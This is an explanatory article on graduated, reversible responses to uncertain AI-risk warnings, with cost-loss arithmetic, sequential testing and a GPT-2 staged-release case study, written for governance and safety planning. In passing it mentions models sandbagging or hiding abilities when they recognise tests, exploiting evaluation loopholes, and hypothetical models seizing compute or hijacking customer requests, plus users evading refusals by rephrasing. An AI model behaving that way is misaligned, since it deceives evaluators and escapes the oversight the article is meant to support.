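# Graduated and Reversible Responses to Uncertain Warnings of AI Risk

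## What a response ladder is and why uncertain warnings call for one

A response ladder is a plan for acting on evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be dangerous when nobody can prove that it is. The plan sets out increasingly severe measures, from extra reporting to a halt in training. It states how strong the evidence must be before each measure takes effect and what must happen before the measure is lifted. Nuclear plants and stock exchanges have long used automatic shutdowns that work on a similar principle. Most such plans for AI date from 2023 or later, and most remain voluntary.

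In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release to see whether they could help a novice develop a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the companies could not rule out meaningful help. This was an uncertain warning, because the result could equally be a sign that the models give such help or that the tests were too crude to tell. Building a working weapon also takes much more than good answers from a model, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much material obstacles still hinder an attacker.

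Suppose a company could only ignore the result or stop everything. If it ignores the result and the models do help, that help could reach a great many people, since at least 700 million now use leading AI systems every week. If it stops everything and the tests were merely crude, researchers, programmers and hospitals lose a useful tool. The company also has no obvious point at which to start again, since the next model will be more capable and the same tests will be no better for ruling out the risk. The companies instead released the models with additional safeguards.

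A response ladder is meant to avoid two failures, paralysis and overreaction. Paralysis is failing to act on mounting evidence because no single piece of it amounts to proof. Overreaction is taking a severe measure on thin evidence, or keeping a reasonable measure in place after the worry behind it has gone. Overreaction can also lead to paralysis. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for handling problems with AI models already in use, warns that staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies. It adds that setting thresholds too high may also be catastrophic, because a developer then misses real emergencies.

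### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the science of AI risk that an international group of experts began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Early measures rest on limited evidence and may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump. In the report's example, academic cheating with general-purpose AI went from negligible to widespread within a year, so an institution that waited for good data would have acted too late.

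The 2026 edition keeps both sides of the dilemma and strengthens the case against haste. Bengio and colleagues now warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. An entrenched ineffective measure is worse than one that is soon removed, so policymakers have to think as hard about how a measure ends as about when it begins. The edition also weakens the case for waiting. Models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so proof of a dangerous ability may not appear before release.

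In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind address the dilemma in their own planning. They grant that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. For each risk, they either prepare measures now or defer until they know more about the relevant capabilities. Deferral has some merit, because later evidence sometimes shows that the worry was unfounded.

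A ladder lets a developer do some of both. The dilemma has its full force only when the developer must either take or reject a single burdensome, permanent measure. With several measures to choose from, a developer can take the less burdensome ones on weak evidence and use what they reveal to decide about the more burdensome ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly identifies transparency infrastructure and early risk assessment as key to resolving the dilemma, which in effect supports making reporting the lowest rung.

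This works only if warnings build up slowly enough for people to respond one rung at a time. The developer will be several rungs too low if a capability appears suddenly, or if a model performs below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A usable ladder therefore has to let people skip rungs. O'Brien and colleagues ask for a way to do this by manually triggering a response when no threshold has been crossed but something looks badly wrong.

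### The parts of a ladder

O'Brien and colleagues give a small example with most of the parts of a response ladder. The danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is the evidence or event that puts a measure into force, in this case demonstrable evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or using the same abilities to design a harmless agent. The rung is the measure itself, and here the developer keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation. The step-down condition is what must be true before the developer relaxes the measure, in this case that the developer has closed the exploit or removed the capability.

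An emergency meeting makes the decision in this example, and a ladder has to specify who attends. O'Brien and colleagues describe ways a company could divide this authority but don't recommend one. Some decisions have to be automatic. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen can't wait for a manager, because the user would have the text by then. Authority can also be spread widely, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it by pulling the Andon cord. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a model hijacks other customers' requests overnight while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts the model down because the company's playbook allows it.

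A ladder also has to assign the burden of proof. It can require somebody to show that the system is dangerous before a measure applies, or require the developer to show that it is safe before going ahead. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found early versions of both designs, with some frameworks tying specific measures to new evidence of risk and others requiring evidence of safety before a release. Evidence of safety usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A ladder can also combine the two designs, so that failing to rule out a danger is enough to move up, but moving down requires showing that the system is safe. Such rules are cautious, and they make measures much easier to impose than to lift.

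A time limit counteracts this, because people who want to keep a measure past its end date must make their case again. When a measure instead lasts until somebody meets a condition, those who want it gone must get the condition met. The measure in the pathogen example has a condition but no end date, so it could run for years if nobody finds a fix. O'Brien and colleagues list what to do in that situation as an unsolved question.

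One proposed model for stepping back down the ladder is how trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments were paused and reviewed. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused trials after a participant fell ill. In such cases, an independent safety board investigates and recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the advice or ask for more. This takes a lot of work when a trial spans several countries. To carry on with one of its trials, AstraZeneca had to get permission from five national regulators on four continents.

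### Four kinds of rung

*Deployment Corrections* remains a useful catalogue of measures a developer can apply to a model in use. It covers models that customers access through the developer's own interface and sorts the measures into five groups.

| Kind of correction | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or serves only an approved list |
| Limits on volume | Caps prompts, automated calls, users or applications |
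| Limits on capability | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can handle at once, or withdraws the option of further training by customers |
| Limits on use | Forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers it off, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves |

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), places these measures on a spectrum and adds that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring and on thresholds that a developer sets beforehand. With those prerequisites included and training added at the top, the measures fall into four kinds of rung.

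Added reporting and monitoring is the mildest response on the ladder. It stops nothing directly, but it helps people learn of problems sooner. A developer that already keeps logs can tighten its monitoring almost at once. Doing so takes staff time, reduces users' privacy and produces a flood of data, which O'Brien and colleagues link to exhaustion and high turnover in security teams. A developer can end the extra monitoring at any time, but it cannot take back information it has already sent to a regulator or a rival. Governments have been slow to set up reporting, considering how little it requires. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them.

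Access restrictions cover the first four rows of the table. They block some users or uses and leave the rest unaffected, and a developer that controls the interface can apply them within minutes, or automatically. They disrupt customers whose products relied on whatever the developer removed. A shorter limit on text, for instance, breaks every application that sends long prompts. The developer can restore the old settings in full. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, because training a model to refuse does not delete the knowledge stored in it, as O'Brien and colleagues note in their catalogue. The extra safeguards of 2025 belong to this family, and 12 companies published or updated frameworks that year describing how they plan to manage such risks.

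A deployment hold keeps a model from outside users, either by delaying its release or by withdrawing it. The developer's staff can still use the model, so a hold does little about dangers that arise inside the company. A hold is much less disruptive before other products depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days, when few products depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or emergency services have built into their work could lead to deaths, so O'Brien and colleagues want such customers to keep a fallback ready, whether an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A hold takes effect quickly and the developer can lift it, but customers who moved to a competitor may not return. The table lists destroying the model in the same row as temporary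 withdrawal, although destruction cannot be undone.

Training halts stop a model from becoming more capable, and they stop whatever it might do during training, but models already in use keep running. The 2023 catalogue has no rung for training halts because it only covers responses from deployment onward. Its closest example is a hypothetical case in which a developer cancels planned further training after a model starts seizing computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. A company can stop its own run quickly and resume later from a saved copy of the model. During the halt, it pays for idle chips and staff, and it cannot recover the lead it loses to rivals who kept going.

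Halting everyone is far slower, because the means to do it do not exist. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a worldwide halt, which they call an "Off Switch", before they agree on whether to use it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as a likely result of the present course, and they want the switch used eventually. The case for preparing does not depend on that forecast, since a rung that takes years to build has to be ready before an emergency. Their condition for ending the halt is harder to accept as part of a graduated scheme. They would require justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and they allow that this could take decades. A halt that long is reversible in name only, and they list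 delayed benefits and some danger of locking in bad institutions among its drawbacks.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Every measure in the 2023 catalogue assumes that the model is on machines the developer controls. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's permission. When a developer publishes the weights for download, copies go to machines it cannot see or reach. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is then no way to withdraw all the copies or ensure they all receive safety updates. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and work where nobody monitors them. Theft or a leak has the same effect.

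Cloud companies keep some control after an open-weight model is released, because they own the data centres where most large-scale use of AI runs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to detect a harmful deployment and shut it down, but this would not stop somebody running a smaller model on private hardware. The last fully effective rung for an open-weight model is therefore a hold before release, which the developer has to decide on with the evidence it has at the time.

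Such a hold has its own downside, because open weights benefit research and groups that could never train a large model themselves. Experts broadly agree on judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that measure, a hold does little good if a comparable model is already public. But each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps can make a dangerous ability widely available without any single release seeming to warrant a hold.

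## Choosing a measure by the odds, the costs and what can be undone

Meteorologists have a simple rule, called the cost-loss model, for deciding when an uncertain warning justifies action, and a developer can use it to choose between rungs. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) explain it in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* with an event planned for Saturday. An organiser who goes ahead in bad weather loses an amount L. An organiser who cancels pays a smaller amount C, whatever the weather. If p is the probability of bad weather, going ahead costs p × L on average and cancelling costs C, so the organiser should cancel when p is greater than C divided by L.

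Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson. They credit Murphy, whose work made it standard in meteorology, with extending it in 1976 to precautions that reduce a loss without eliminating it. Most measures against AI risk, including filters and deployment holds, also only reduce the loss, so the rule needs a fourth quantity, r, the share of the loss that a measure averts. A developer should take a measure when p × r × L exceeds C, where p is now the probability that the warning is true and L is the loss if it is.

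When C is small compared with L, the rule allows many false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. Answering a cry of "wolf" takes six villagers an hour each, which costs $60 at $10 an hour, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600 at $200 each. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false. In the fable, the villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith show that the best threshold for a warning rises when people stop responding.

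### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000 units if the developer did nothing. The developer can choose from four measures, each more expensive and more effective than the last.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Access limits | 10 | 0.30 | 3.6% |
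| Deployment hold | 60 | 0.70 | 12.5% |
| Training halt | 200 | 0.95 | 56% |

The switching point is the probability of danger above which a measure becomes a better choice than the one in the row above it (for reporting, better than doing nothing). It equals the extra cost divided by the extra loss averted if the danger is real. Going from a hold to a halt costs 140 units more and averts another 250 units of loss, so the switching point is 140/250, or 56%.

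Comparing each measure only with doing nothing would lead a developer to halt training far too early. A halt costs 200 and averts a loss of up to 950, so it beats doing nothing once the probability passes 21%. But at 21%, a hold averts most of the same loss for less than a third of the cost.

The same arithmetic can show that a rung is unnecessary. If a training halt cost only 80 units, the developer would do best to go straight from access limits to a halt at a probability of about 11%, and a hold would not be the best choice at any probability. For every rung to be useful, the switching points must rise from each rung to the next.

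### What an alarm is worth

The developer now needs the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose 2% of models like this one are dangerous, and the developer has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the test flags 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Since 16 of the 114 alarms are true, a single alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 14%, which is above the switching point for a hold.

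In this example, a hold is the right response even though 86% of first alarms are false. Holding all 114 flagged models costs 6,840 units and averts 11,200, for a net gain of 4,360. Limiting access to the same models would gain 3,660. Halting training would lose 7,600 because each false alarm would cost so much.

If further tests are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by eight, because an alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Each clean result multiplies the odds by two-ninths.

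| Results so far | Probability of danger | Best measure |
|---|---|---|
| One clean test | 0.45% | None |
| One alarm | 14% | Deployment hold |
| An alarm, then a clean retest | 3.5% | Reporting |
| Two alarms | 57% | Training halt |

The last two rows are very close to a switching point. If the test wrongly flagged 11% of safe models instead of 10%, two alarms would give a probability of 52% and the developer should keep the hold. Developers are unlikely to know their error rates that precisely, but a mistake near a switching point does little harm because the measures on either side have almost the same expected loss. At 57%, a halt is better than a hold by less than 2 units in an expected total of about 228. Choosing a measure several rungs away from the best one adds much more to the expected loss.

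The test also misses four of the 20 dangerous models. Their results are clean, so the developer takes no measure against them, and together they cause a loss of 4,000 units. Changing how the developer responds to alarms cannot prevent that loss. Preventing it takes a better test, or a low-rung measure applied to every model, with or without an alarm.

A bare alarm also gives people less information than the probability behind it. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near the Dallas–Fort Worth area about how they would respond to tornado warnings. About 19% said they would take active, costly steps if the probability of a tornado was 25%, compared with 51% at a probability of 50% and 84% if a tornado was certain. For an ordinary warning with no probability, 80% said they would act, although about 70% of tornado warnings are false alarms. Howard and colleagues estimate that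 including probabilities would save US firms between $2.3 billion and $7.6 billion a year, but this relies on firms' stated responses to hypothetical situations. Still, a hospital and a games company that use the same AI model have very different costs and losses, and a published probability would let each choose its own response.

### What a hold buys

The example so far treats the choice of a measure as final. In practice, a developer can use a hold to learn more and then choose again, so the hold is worth more than the harm it averts.

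Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, established this point for the development of natural land. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but can't restore it once it is developed. If better information is on its way, preservation has extra value because the owner can still use that information. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls this quasi-option value and also credits Claude Henry, who published on the subject in the same year. The value exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more.

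In the example, if no further testing is possible after one alarm, the developer's best choice is to keep the hold in place. The expected total is then 102 units, counting both the cost of the hold and the harm that gets past it. If the developer can retest the model during a two-week hold, the retest has an 80% chance of coming back clean, which lets the developer step down to reporting, with an expected total of 34. The other 20% of the time, a second alarm leads to a halt, with an expected total of 228. The expected total with the retest is therefore 73, so the retest is worth 29 units. A two-week hold is worthwhile if it costs less than that and little harm gets through in the meantime.

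Testing before release matters most for a model with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. Suppose the developer hasn't tested the model, so the probability of danger is still 2%. Releasing it at once gives an expected loss of 20 units. Testing it first, and holding it back if the test raises an alarm, reduces the expected loss to about 15.6 units, so the test is worth about 4.4 units. The same test is worth nothing to the developer after an open release, because the developer can no longer act on the result.

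These gains depend on how the developer learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. Some evidence about AI models does arrive that way, such as the results of laboratory tests. Other evidence, such as how criminals exploit a model, comes only from use. A complete hold stops the developer from gathering this second kind of evidence, and it produces no information at all if nobody runs tests in the meantime. A release to a small group of monitored users may teach the developer more.

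Holds can also have irreversible costs. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, may be irreversible, and gives the example of equipment that has only one use, such as fishing boats. A developer that loses its customers to a competitor during a hold may not get them back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, supports the general preference for flexibility in more situations than economists had recognised. It also identifies an exception for cases where people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

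Jewson and colleagues consider the reverse situation, in which the cautious choice costs more the longer one waits. Their organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. The right choice depends on how much the forecast is likely to change overnight, which they estimate from past forecasts. With real temperature data, their method made better decisions overall than three simpler schemes, although the best of those beat it for some settings. AI developers face the same choice when a danger is growing during training, but they have no long record of how much results tend to change from one test to the next.

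### When to stop testing

A hold that lasts until the developer is certain will never end. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis came across a version of this problem as analysts for the US government during the Second World War, and it led the statistician Abraham Wald to formulate sequential analysis. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave the method its standard form.

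In Wald's method, the results determine how many tests are run. After each test, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. Testing stops when this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. The limits are calculated from the error rates the tester will accept. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of condemning a safe model and a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous one, the upper limit is 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01) and the lower limit is about 0.05 (0.05 divided by 0.99).

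With the test in the example, two alarms give a ratio of 64, so testing continues, and a third alarm in a row is enough to judge the model dangerous. Two clean results at the start are just enough to clear the model, but if the first result is an alarm, it takes four clean results after it. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, which is useful when each observation prolongs a hold by a week. However, the proof covers a choice between two precisely stated hypotheses, and real models can be dangerous to many different degrees.

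The method also guards against cheating by selective reporting. In the example, a dangerous model passes any single test one time in five. If the developer may run three tests and report only the best result, such a model has an almost even chance of producing the clean result that lifts the hold. Under Wald's method every result counts, including the alarms, and the developer sets the limits before seeing any of them.

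Another reason to stop testing is that the next result may not be useful enough to justify the test. After one alarm, a retest is worth 29 units because it could easily change the measure. After one clean result, a retest is worth less than a tenth of a unit, since even an alarm would only bring the probability of danger back up to 3.5% and justify some reporting. A developer should therefore spend most of its testing effort on models that have already set off an alarm. The drawback is that one in five of the dangerous models caught by the first test will pass the second and be moved down to reporting.

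### Why the way down needs its own threshold

If a ladder has a single switching point between two rungs, some models will move up and down repeatedly. Suppose a model's estimated probability of danger is 13% one week, 12% the next and 13% the week after. If the threshold is 12.5%, the developer imposes a hold, lifts it and imposes it again, although it has learned almost nothing new. Every move disrupts customers and staff.

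The remedy is to include the losses from switching measures. If imposing a hold adds 5 units of loss through disruption and lifting it adds another 5 through relaunch work, the developer should move from access limits to a hold only above 13.75%, where the loss averted exceeds 55 units. It should return to access limits only below 11.25%, where the loss averted is less than 45. Between those points, it keeps the measure already in force. *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) finds the same pattern in investment, where a firm neither adds nor sheds capital while the value to the firm of one more unit lies between two critical values.

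The gap between the probability at which a developer imposes a measure and the lower probability at which it lifts the measure should depend on what the developer can undo. A developer can lift a hold on a model that it runs on its own machines and reimpose it the same day, so a narrow gap is enough. A release of open weights can't be undone, so the probability should be much lower before the developer lifts a hold on one. A halt, the most severe measure, can make a developer lose a lead that it will never regain, so the probability for imposing one should be higher. A gap wider than these considerations justify would be an overreaction.

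### Where the numbers come from

A meteorologist can check a 10% forecast against thousands of past days. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics or models that escape human control, and informed people disagree widely about how likely they are. A developer would have to guess a figure like the 2% in the example.

However, you don't need an exact probability to choose a measure from a ladder. You only have to know which two switching points the probability lies between. In the example, estimates of 15%, 30% and 50% all lead to a hold, so people with those estimates can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. Their disagreement matters only when a switching point falls between their estimates, and the question for further tests is then which side of that point the probability is on.

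Disagreement about the size of the loss is harder to work around, because every switching point is inversely proportional to L. If the loss is 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the switching point for a hold falls to 1.25% and for a halt to 5.6%, so the developer should hold every untested model and halt training after a single alarm. Someone who regards human extinction as a possible outcome may put L higher still, and the ladder would then lead to a halt in almost every case. Many arguments that seem to be about the strength of a warning are probably about L.

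Averages may also be the wrong guide to a loss that can happen only once. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a month of daily forecasts of a rare hazard. The warning system that minimized the average loss raised a false alarm on 8% of the days without a hazard, while the one that best limited the worst monthly totals did so on 23% of them. A government that fears catastrophe more than expense therefore has a reason to accept more false alarms than the cost-loss rule allows.

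The example also assumes that the second test is independent of the first. Two tests of the same AI model often share weaknesses, especially if the same team wrote both or both use the same kind of question. If the second test flags 90% of the dangerous models that the first one flagged and half of the safe ones, instead of a tenth, a second alarm raises the probability from 14% to only 23%, and the developer should keep the hold instead of halting. Clean results can mislead in the same way. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities may pass the tenth as easily as the first, so ten clean results could be little stronger evidence than one. Stephenson makes the same assumption of independence about weather events and calls it questionable, since hot days come in runs, and he notes that dependence generally makes total losses more variable. Developers should therefore give repeated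 tests less weight and look for a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with human volunteers after a written test.

A developer's interests can also bias the numbers. It pays most of the cost of a hold, but most of the loss from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If a developer counts only a tenth of that loss, the switching point for a hold rises from 12.5% to 125%, so it will never hold a model. It can get a similar result less conspicuously by overstating how well its cheaper safeguards work. If it claims that access limits avert 55% of the loss instead of 30%, the switching point for a hold rises from 12.5% to 33%, and a single alarm no longer justifies one. Outsiders would find this claim hard to challenge, since nobody can observe how much of a hypothetical loss a safeguard would avert.

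As safeguards, the developer can publish its numbers before testing begins, and a regulator or outside reviewer can set L. Outsiders can also run the calculation in reverse, as Howard and colleagues did with their tornado survey. They divided what it cost a firm to respond by the probability at which it would act to estimate the loss that the firm thought it could prevent. An average firm that pays about $12,900 to respond and acts at 25% must expect to save about $51,700. In the same way, a developer that estimates a 30% chance of danger and still releases its model with access limits is acting as if the loss would be less than 417 units. If it has publicly described the danger as catastrophic, it should explain the discrepancy. This check assumes that the developer's estimates of cost and effectiveness are honest, so it can reveal inconsistency but not every bias.

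### Rules that do without a probability

Some decision rules avoid the dispute over probability by using only the possible outcomes. The table gives the total cost of each measure in the example, including any harm it fails to prevent, first if the model is dangerous and then if it is safe. Regret is that total minus the total for the measure that would have been best in hindsight.

| Measure | Total if dangerous | Total if safe | Greatest regret |
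|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 750 |
| Reporting | 951 | 1 | 701 |
| Access limits | 710 | 10 | 460 |
| Deployment hold | 360 | 60 | 110 |
| Training halt | 250 | 200 | 200 |

A developer that minimizes its worst-case total will choose a training halt, whose worst total is 250. It would make that choice for every model, even one that had never set off an alarm, so this rule rules out a ladder of graduated responses. A developer that minimizes its greatest possible regret will choose a hold. Its total will then be 110 units higher than with a training halt if the model proves dangerous, and it will have wasted 60 units if the model proves safe.

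The regret rule gives a more moderate answer, but it still depends on L and favours a halt once the loss exceeds 1,360 units. It also ignores evidence, so on its own it would lead the developer to hold every model it trained. The developer can use a test to decide which models the rule applies to. If the test rules out the danger, the developer releases the model. If it doesn't, the developer holds the model without having to estimate the odds.

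## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it. Laboratories at the time usually published their models in full so that other researchers could check and reuse them. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds. OpenAI then released the model in steps over nine months. People who doubt new warnings about AI still cite the episode.

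OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue almost any opening for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. Its evidence was a set of sample texts that staff had picked by hand, plus a version of the model that wrote Amazon reviews to match a chosen star rating. OpenAI was therefore responding to a demonstration of ability, and it published no measurement of how much the model would help a propagandist. It admitted that it was not sure its release decision was right.

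The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million, along with a technical paper, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. The sizes and months in the table below come from OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's earlier posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models.

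| Date (2019) | Parameters released | Still withheld | What OpenAI said would come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Three larger versions | A public discussion of the strategy in six months |
| May | 355 million | Two larger versions, except from partners | A fuller analysis at the six-month mark |
| August | 774 million | The full model, except from partners | Full release in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
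| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Nothing | |

### What OpenAI learned between releases

In May, OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and said it wanted to give people time to assess each model before the next one came out. It judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried a much lower risk of misuse than the full model, and that many groups could already train something as good. It also listed other factors, such as the demand for beneficial uses and the role of humans in producing the text. It did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what result would have stopped the release.

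OpenAI's staff had meanwhile been reading public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the February announcement, so the warning itself may have prompted some of it.

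Along with the May model, OpenAI published a large set of texts written by all four versions so that others could build detectors without having the larger models. OpenAI's own simple detector distinguished GPT-2's writing from ordinary web text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when GPT-2 could choose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, but a forger would not have to use that restriction.

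By August, four universities and institutes were studying the models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The agreement required a partner to report every four weeks and to submit manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. It negotiated these terms at length with each partner.

The first results, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, included a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. Detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more.

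Detectors need to be this accurate because, when synthetic text is rare, most of the articles a less accurate detector flags are not synthetic. If 1% of articles are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about 84% of the articles it flags, compared with about 9% for one that is right 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI said that the credibility research made it more cautious, but it announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. Its case for the release was that it had seen minimal evidence of misuse, that people were using the smaller models to write code and correct grammar, and that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2.

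The same pattern recurred in November, when OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had produced propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadism, by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing. OpenAI's best detector now caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company still considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Middlebury's researchers found a partial remedy. An existing detector caught few of the propaganda texts but almost never flagged human writing, so one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

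OpenAI's main new argument for release came from a second Cornell study, this time using articles that had not been selected by hand. Readers scored the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's articles at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that the full model added little beyond the 774-million model. That is a fair comparison of marginal risk, but most of the increase had come with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had already released in August.

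### The quarrel over the hold

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that language researchers had mostly reacted badly. They argued that the model was merely a larger version of existing ones and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, which The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* conceded was normal practice. One of the resulting headlines told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The digital-rights group EFF had a better complaint, that OpenAI had given a few journalists, but not academics, access to the full model. This doesn't settle OpenAI's motive, since a company that wanted a public debate would also have called the press.

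EFF also criticized the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe a fake article, and OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the full model. EFF wanted academics to have full access in the meantime. OpenAI partly addressed the criticism in May, when it set out a staged plan and began sharing the larger models with partners.

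Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, went further in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that technologies of deception lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as Photoshop did, and that GPT-2's samples were too incoherent to misuse directly. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong raw samples, and the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories. The Cornell results also weaken his argument. Readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

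Zhang and EFF both feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop publishing. Vanya Cohen, who helped build a replica of GPT-2 at Brown University, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model held back work on countermeasures, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. In OpenAI's tests, however, a detector built on a different kind of model beat one built on a GPT-2 of equal size. But OpenAI had an interest in that result, and Cohen could not have run the same test on the full model. More generally, *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concludes that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security, where the practice of publishing flaws began.

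The defenders mostly accepted that the danger was modest. Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, replied to Zhang in The Gradient with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing that a low-stakes case was the right place to build habits for harder ones. He expected somebody to replicate the model within months whatever OpenAI did. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

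Other developers followed the precedent for a few months. The makers of Grover, a similar model trained to write news, released it in stages, and the Israeli start-up AI21 published only a model the size of GPT-2's public version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and then decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. He conceded in an *Addendum* that his copy would have had less effect than the original, but thought that releasing it would undermine his message. Cohen and a colleague at Brown published their own copy in August, partly to show that the model could be replicated. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews, treats staged release as dependent on this kind of coordination. Withholding a model is a weak step in a graduated response if one student can end it by publishing a copy.

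### GPT-2 as a response ladder

OpenAI could not reverse any step of the release, because nobody can recall published weights. If criminals had started using the 355-million-parameter model in June, OpenAI could only have withheld the larger ones. The design was still sensible, because OpenAI could learn from real use of a weak model before deciding whether to release a stronger one. But the method depends on danger growing gradually with size. If a model becomes useful to propagandists only above a certain quality, the absence of misuse of smaller versions is weak evidence about the next one.

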